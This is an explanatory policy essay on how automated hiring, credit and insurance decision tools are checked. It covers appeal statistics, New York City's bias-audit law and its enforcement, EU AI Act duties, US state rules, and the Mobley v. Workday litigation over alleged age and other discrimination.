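### What overturned appeals show

An appeal can change the result, and most American health plans must let people appeal first to the insurer and then to an independent reviewer. Appeals also produce evidence about the model, but that evidence is easy to misread.

Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 claims, and policyholders appeal 100 of the denials and win 80. The 80% success rate applies only to the denials that were appealed. If the appeal decisions are correct, 80 of those denials were wrong and 20 were right. The share of all denials that were wrong could then be anywhere from 0.8%, if the other 9,900 were all right, to 99.8%, if they were all wrong.

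The 80% figure would hold for all denials only if people with good and bad cases were equally likely to appeal. Two very different insurers could have the same appeal record:

| | Wrong denials | Appeals against them | Correct denials | Appeals against them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First insurer | 500 | 80 (16%) | 9,500 | 20 (0.2%) |
| Second insurer | 8,000 | 80 (1%) | 2,000 | 20 (1%) |

At the first insurer, 5% of denials are wrong and people with good cases are much more likely to appeal. At the second, 80% are wrong and hardly anyone appeals.

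In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers wholly or partly denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care, according to KFF, an American health policy research organisation. Patients and their doctors appealed about 12% of these denials, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed about 82% of those. If the insurers decided every appeal correctly, anywhere from about 10% to about 98% of all the denials were wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were mistakes. These figures cover all denials, whether or not the insurer used a model.

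Appeal decisions can also be mistaken, and an independent reviewer may overturn them, as happened with Nick van Terheyden's blood test. In other cases, the patient's doctor sends a missing record with the appeal, and the insurer reverses a denial that may have been correct on the information it first had. Such a reversal is evidence of a problem with collecting documents, not necessarily with the model.

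Overturned denials are still useful as a warning. Suppose the insurer installs a new version of its model, and denials stay at 10,000 a month but overturned denials rise from 80 to 130. Chance alone would rarely produce an increase that large. The model may be making more mistakes, or more people may be appealing, perhaps because of a news report. If 45 of the extra 50 overturned denials concern the same scan, an auditor can start by checking other denials for that scan against the policy, including those that nobody appealed.

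Estimating the overall error rate requires a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. If experts review 200 of the 9,900 unappealed denials and find 30 wrong, about 15% of the 9,900 were wrong. Adding the 80 successful appeals brings the estimate to about 16% of all denials, or roughly 11% to 21% allowing for sampling error. The sample is still needed when few denials are overturned on appeal, because that could mean either that the model is accurate or that people have given up on appealing.

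### The burden on the person harmed

To use any of these remedies, the refused person has to recognise that she has a right, write to the correct company, understand its answer and often meet a deadline while she is ill or out of work. Cigna expected few people to appeal its PxDx refusals. *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* (Ponce Del Castillo, 2026) argues that if the EU's proposed changes mean companies no longer have to document what they do, individuals, and workers in particular, may find it harder to prove a violation.

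Appeals can also make outcomes less equal. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 100 people in each of two groups. In the first group, 10 people appeal, but in the second, where fewer people have the time or can pay for advice, only 2 do. If every appeal succeeds, 90 people in the first group and 98 in the second are still wrongly refused.

Individual remedies can miss a pattern even if everyone uses them. In the earlier example, a model shortlisted 50 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 equally qualified women. All 60 rejected women could ask for reasons, and each could receive an accurate explanation that the employer preferred candidates with more experience. These explanations would not reveal the gap because they would not describe how the model treated the men.

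One answer to this objection is to combine cases. EU law lets a person authorise a non-profit organisation to complain on her behalf, and a union or newspaper can collect the explanations many people have received. Volunteered explanations won't be a representative sample, but an auditor can check them for contradictions and use them to decide which cases to test.

A class action can combine thousands of small claims. The Act at issue in the Eightfold case provides for damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation. Few applicants would sue for that alone, but a class of 100,000 could claim between $10 million and $100 million. This gives a vendor a strong reason to send notices and let people dispute their scores, though it could do both without making the scores more accurate.

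A person may need her own remedy even when an audit finds no pattern. A model can select two groups at the same rate and still reject one applicant because software misread her start date. Her complaint may be the first evidence of that fault. If the deployer then reruns every application the software misread, it can also correct the results of people who never complained.

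## Who must audit these systems, and are the duties enforced?

An applicant can challenge her own rejection, but someone else has to look for patterns across thousands of decisions, and few laws require anyone to do so. New York City has enforced a rule requiring annual audits of some hiring tools since July 2023, and the European Union will require vendors to test and document their hiring tools from 2 December 2027. In most of the United States, a company faces scrutiny only if a regulator investigates it or applicants sue.

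### What New York City's audit measures

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* prohibits employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The law covers hiring and promotion, so it doesn't apply to a bank's credit model or an insurer's claims model. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules define this as relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a conclusion that people had reached.

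For a tool that returns verdicts, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For a tool that returns scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a *scoring rate*, the share of a group that scored above the median for the whole sample. But few employers interview everyone above the median. Suppose 500 people in group A and 500 in group B apply for a job, and B's average score is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. If scores follow normal curves with the same spread, about 275 people in A and 225 in B score above the median. That gives a ratio of 0.82, the only one the published audit would show. If the employer interviews the top 100, about 61 come from A and 39 from B, a ratio of 0.64.

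*Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, calls these audits "disparate impact" studies because they measure one kind of bias against a narrow set of groups. The audits don't test whether the tool picks good candidates. They also don't cover age or disability, so they would not have examined the age claim in Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday.

The auditor can't have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and she can't have a financial interest in the vendor or the employer. But the vendor or employer usually hires her, so she is an external auditor, not a third-party one. The employer has to post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's rules also require the employer to explain how candidates can ask for another selection process, but don't require it to agree, although DLA Piper describes this as a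 right to "opt out".

Mondaq's *New York City Releases New Guidance* (2023) reports that the employer also does not have to act on the results. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The law does preserve applicants' right to sue under other laws, and the published ratio would help them do so.

The data used also limits what an audit can show. Several employers can share one audit of their combined records. An employer can rely on that audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool, so a first-time user can post results that include none of its own applicants. Combining employers' records can also hide gaps at individual positions, as it did in the pymetrics data. The city doesn't allow auditors to infer race or sex from other data, so applicants who leave those questions blank aren't counted in the ratios.

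### Few employers post an audit

In September 2023, two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black found published results from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). *Null Compliance* checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of the Fortune 500 used hiring software, but much of that software may not meet the law's definition.

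An employer with no posted audit may be breaking the law, may never have used such a tool, or may have stopped using one. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had avoided the tools because of the law, even without enforcement. An employer may also have decided that the law doesn't apply because its recruiters play the main role, a gap that Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* describes. An outsider looking at the company's website can't tell these cases apart, which is the problem *Null Compliance* is named for.

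Employers also have an incentive to post nothing. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or about $548,000 for one violation that continues for a year. If an employer thinks it has a 1% chance of paying that, its expected cost is about $5,500. An employer that posts a poor ratio, by contrast, gives every rejected applicant evidence for a lawsuit. State bills that Fisher Phillips describes would change these incentives by letting applicants sue both the employers that use the tools and the companies that build and sell them.

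### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. The difference probably comes from how the two teams checked. The department had mostly not used its own investigation procedures or consulted the city's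 technology office.

The 17 are potential violations, and several may belong to one company. If each belonged to a different company, more than half of the 32 companies would have had one. The department took the 32 from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed companies with posted audits, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that had posted nothing, where the most serious violations would be.

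The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about. Even with a working helpline, most applicants would have had nothing to report, because they don't know when an employer hides its use of a tool.

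The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Its lack of evidence is a weak defense, since it had little means of getting any. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to track complaints properly, monitor annual audits and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

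### More staff in 2026, but the same audit

The department has changed since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that its new commissioner, Sam Levine, announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists in September 2026 to help build cases. The mayor also plans to add 71 positions to the department's staff of 450. On 1 October, the department and two other city agencies declared that a company can't escape responsibility for breaking the law by blaming an algorithm, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). A rule proposed on 20 October would add that principle to the city's consumer-protection rules.

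The city has also ordered a study of how these tools affect employees under *Local Law 25 of 2026*. None of these measures changes what a bias audit must calculate or which tools need one. The new analysts could find employers that use a covered tool without an audit, but an employer that posts a pooled ratio from an old version of its vendor's model might still comply.

### The European Union's AI Act

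The AI Act covers more uses and requires more evidence. Its list of high-risk systems includes those used for hiring, credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but probably not those used for claims decisions. The duties for these systems were originally set to apply from August 2026.

Most of the duties fall on the vendor, which the Act calls the provider. It has to manage known risks, examine its training and test data for bias, and show that the system is accurate enough for its purpose. It has to build the system to record events automatically and to let a person understand, override and stop it. The design must also help human overseers stay aware of automation bias. After the sale, the vendor has to monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents.

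For hiring, credit and insurance systems, the vendor checks its own conformity. It compares its documents and procedures with the Act's requirements, signs a declaration and enters the system in an EU database. No outside auditor has to see the model first. National market surveillance authorities (for banks, normally the existing financial supervisor) can check afterwards. They can demand the documents, the training data and, in some circumstances, the source code, and they can order a company to correct or withdraw a system. Breaches of these duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

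Self-assessment is practical because the vendor already has the weights, the data and the staff who understand them. Its weakness is that the vendor also chooses the tests. The Act sets no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so a vendor could report a pooled ratio of 0.90 and call its model fair. To dispute this, an authority needs enough specialists to repeat the analysis position by position. New York's experience shows that a review without them can miss problems.

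The deployer has to follow the vendor's instructions, assign trained overseers with the authority to act, and monitor the system in use. It also has to tell applicants that it uses the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Six months may be too short to detect a pattern. A company that receives 40 applications a year for one job would have about 20 in six months of logs, too few to distinguish even a large gap from chance.

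Some deployers also have to assess how a system will affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of the listed credit and insurance systems, but not to an ordinary private employer that screens job applicants. Those covered must describe who will be affected, what harm could follow, how people will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong, and then notify the authority.

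### What American states require

No American state requires an annual published audit like New York City's for all these uses. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has treated an employer's use of AI that has a discriminatory effect as a civil rights violation, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that the law also bars employers from using postcodes as a substitute for protected characteristics and requires them to notify employees when they use AI. The rules on the content and timing of those notices were still in draft in June 2026. An employer can comply with the notice duty without measuring anything, but it takes a legal risk if it doesn't know its selection rates.

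According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), Connecticut's SB 5 took effect on 1 October 2026 and stops employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. Mills calls this the strictest employer-liability provision in any state. It may change less than that suggests, because American employers were already responsible for selection tests they bought from others, and applicants still have to prove the discrimination.

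California encourages employers to test automated decision systems for bias but doesn't require it. Its employment regulations, in force since October 2025, let a court consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good the tests were and what it did about the results. They also require employers to keep data from these systems for four years. Separate privacy regulations give businesses until 1 January 2027 to offer notices and other rights when they use automated systems for significant decisions, including hiring and lending.

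AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct by enrolled auditors. Employers could use the register to find auditors, but enrolment would not show that an auditor's methods are sound, just as posting an audit in New York does not show that its data are suitable.

In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk decision systems that would have required deployers to carry out impact assessments, but the state postponed it in 2025 before those duties applied. Colorado's insurance rules already require life, health and private car insurers to govern and document their use of outside consumer data and models built on it. These rules may not cover a claims model that uses only medical records.

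Insurance regulators elsewhere rely on their existing power to examine companies. In 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which drafts model rules for the states, issued a bulletin on AI that about half the states have adopted. Regulators who adopt it expect insurers to keep a written programme for their AI systems, including those used for claims, to test the systems for errors and bias, and to provide documents on request. California's law on medical refusals goes further and lets the state inspect the software itself. These examinations can give regulators far more access than any policyholder has, but a regulator has to decide to carry one out, and the findings often stay confidential.

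### A lawsuit as an audit

*Mobley v. Workday* shows how applicants can force an examination that no government agency has ordered. Mobley argues that Workday acted as the employers' agent because they had handed it part of the job of choosing candidates. In July 2024 the court let that theory proceed, Law and the Workplace reports. It dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, according to ITPro's *The claims in the suit are false*. If the agency theory succeeds, applicants can sue one vendor for the effect of its software at many employers; otherwise they may have to sue each employer separately.

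On 16 May 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over and invite them to join a collective action over age discrimination. More than 15,000 people joined. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that this first stage has a low bar. In the second stage, after the two sides exchange evidence, the court looks more closely at whether the applicants' situations are similar enough for their claims to be decided together.

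An audit through litigation depends on the skill and money of the side that brings it. In the Workday case, the exchange of evidence went slowly. According to the court's January 2026 order, the plaintiffs asked for six more months a week before a major deadline, saying that Workday had produced documents late or incompletely. The judge, Rita Lin, wrote that the conduct of the plaintiffs' lawyers raised serious questions about whether they could adequately represent so many people.

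In June 2026 Judge Lin refused to dismiss most of the claims. ITPro reports that she ruled that California's discrimination law applies even when employers use Workday's software in other states. She also kept a claim that the software penalises proxies for disability or illness, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday says that the claims are false, that its customers control hiring, and that its technology looks only at qualifications, not protected traits. Even if it does, disparities could remain, because Gaebler and colleagues found almost the same differences after removing names and pronouns from applications.

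In September the plaintiffs asked the court to certify classes for race, sex, age and disability as well. They argued that the case was too expensive and complex for individuals to bring alone (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, their theory is that Workday's tools apply common screening logic across employers, so a court can decide once whether that logic discriminates.

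Workday opposed the classes on 10 November 2026 and asked the court to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday says the three disputed features were built by two companies and trained on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It argues that for most of the 15,000 people, there is no evidence that any of the features scored them. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

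The filings also describe the outcomes that plaintiffs reported from about 600 employers, only 112 of which had enabled a disputed feature. Workday says the plaintiffs were rejected or heard nothing whether or not the employer had enabled one. This is weak evidence that the features have no effect. If 2% of older applicants got an interview with the features off and 1% with them on, the features would halve their chances, yet at least 98% would report rejection or silence in either case. People who sue over rejections are even less likely to report success.

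A useful comparison would need the selection rates of older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer, adjusted for the jobs they applied for. The plaintiffs don't have those rates. Workday says that the data their expert received contained no ages, and that she did not analyse age or give an opinion on causes. *(A collective made up only of rejected people over 40 can't supply the missing comparison group.)*

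The case also shows that good auditing can make it harder to sue as a group. An auditor should test each position separately, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend. But the more the results differ between positions, the easier it is for Workday to argue that no single answer applies to everyone.

Disclosure in the lawsuit against Workday could reveal which applications each feature scored, how employers configured it, what data its developers trained it on and whether recruiters opened low-scoring files. But in 2026 the court ruled that lawyer-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, according to Law360. Workday can therefore tell the public that it tests rigorously while withholding the results from the people suing it. DLA Piper suggests that New York employers consider a similar "privileged review" of their bias audits. Privilege may encourage companies to look for faults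 they would otherwise prefer not to find, but it also lets them withhold the findings from the people those faults have harmed.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Without the intent claim, Mobley's case rests on *disparate impact*, the rule that a practice can be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, regardless of intent. Under the main federal employment law, applicants must first show that a particular practice caused the unequal effect. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Applicants still win if they show that the employer refused an equally good alternative with a smaller effect. Age claims follow a somewhat different test that is more favorable to employers.

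The EEOC once supported this approach in the Workday case. It backed Mobley against an early motion to dismiss and cited its own AI guidance, which it later deleted, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The EEOC then ordered pending disparate-impact cases closed, and in 2026 it planned to withdraw its adverse-impact guidance. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, which include many hospitals and universities.

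According to Trump's order, the doctrine treats unequal results as a sign of discrimination even when an employer has no unfair policy or motive. This gives employers a reason to balance results by race to avoid being sued, and the order describes that balancing as itself discriminatory. Suppose a warehouse job requires a forklift licence, which 60% of one group's applicants have and 40% of another's. A model that checks only for the licence has an impact ratio of 0.67. The employer has a good defence but may have to pay lawyers and experts to present it.

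Supporters reply that the defence exists for this case. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which a company required a high school diploma and test scores for jobs that people without them were already doing well. The requirements excluded far more Black applicants than White ones. The Supreme Court held them unlawful without proof that the company meant to discriminate, and Congress wrote the rule into statute in 1991. Intent is even harder to prove when a model is trained on past decisions, because its developers may not have known about a gap. If liability required intent, hardly any of the disparities that audits measure would have legal consequences.

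The critics' point about cost has some merit, because selective labels make it hard for an employer to prove that its model picks better workers. This difficulty is also a reason to test a model before relying on it.

Applicants can still sue, but they lose the help of an agency that can open an investigation itself, demand an employer's records and pay for the analysis. A vendor whose model produces a gap now has less to fear from the federal government, and more from state agencies and lawyers willing to finance a case like Mobley's.

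### How the mechanisms compare

| Mechanism | Who starts it | Access | Must anyone act on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City bias audit | The employer, if it decides that the law applies | Past verdicts or scores, sometimes from other employers, or test data | No, beyond publishing a summary |
| EU conformity assessment | The vendor | Its own model, data and documents | Yes, the vendor has to fix failures before selling the system |
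| EU market surveillance | A national authority | Documents and data, and sometimes source code | Yes, the authority can order changes and seek penalties |
| Insurance examination | A state regulator | Documents on request, and in California the software | Yes, if the regulator finds a violation |
| Lawsuit | Applicants or policyholders | Whatever the court orders, except privileged material | Only after a court order or a settlement |
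| Independent study | Researchers or reporters | Public tools, or records a company agrees to share | No |

Suppose the employer in the earlier example hires in New York. Its true ratio among the people it interviews is 0.64, but its annual audit reports 0.82, and the city has no reason to object. A rejected applicant could sue to obtain the scores and find the lower figure, but has little reason to do so after seeing 0.82 on the employer's website. If the city required auditors to use the employer's actual cut-off, the first audit would show the gap without giving anyone more access to the model.
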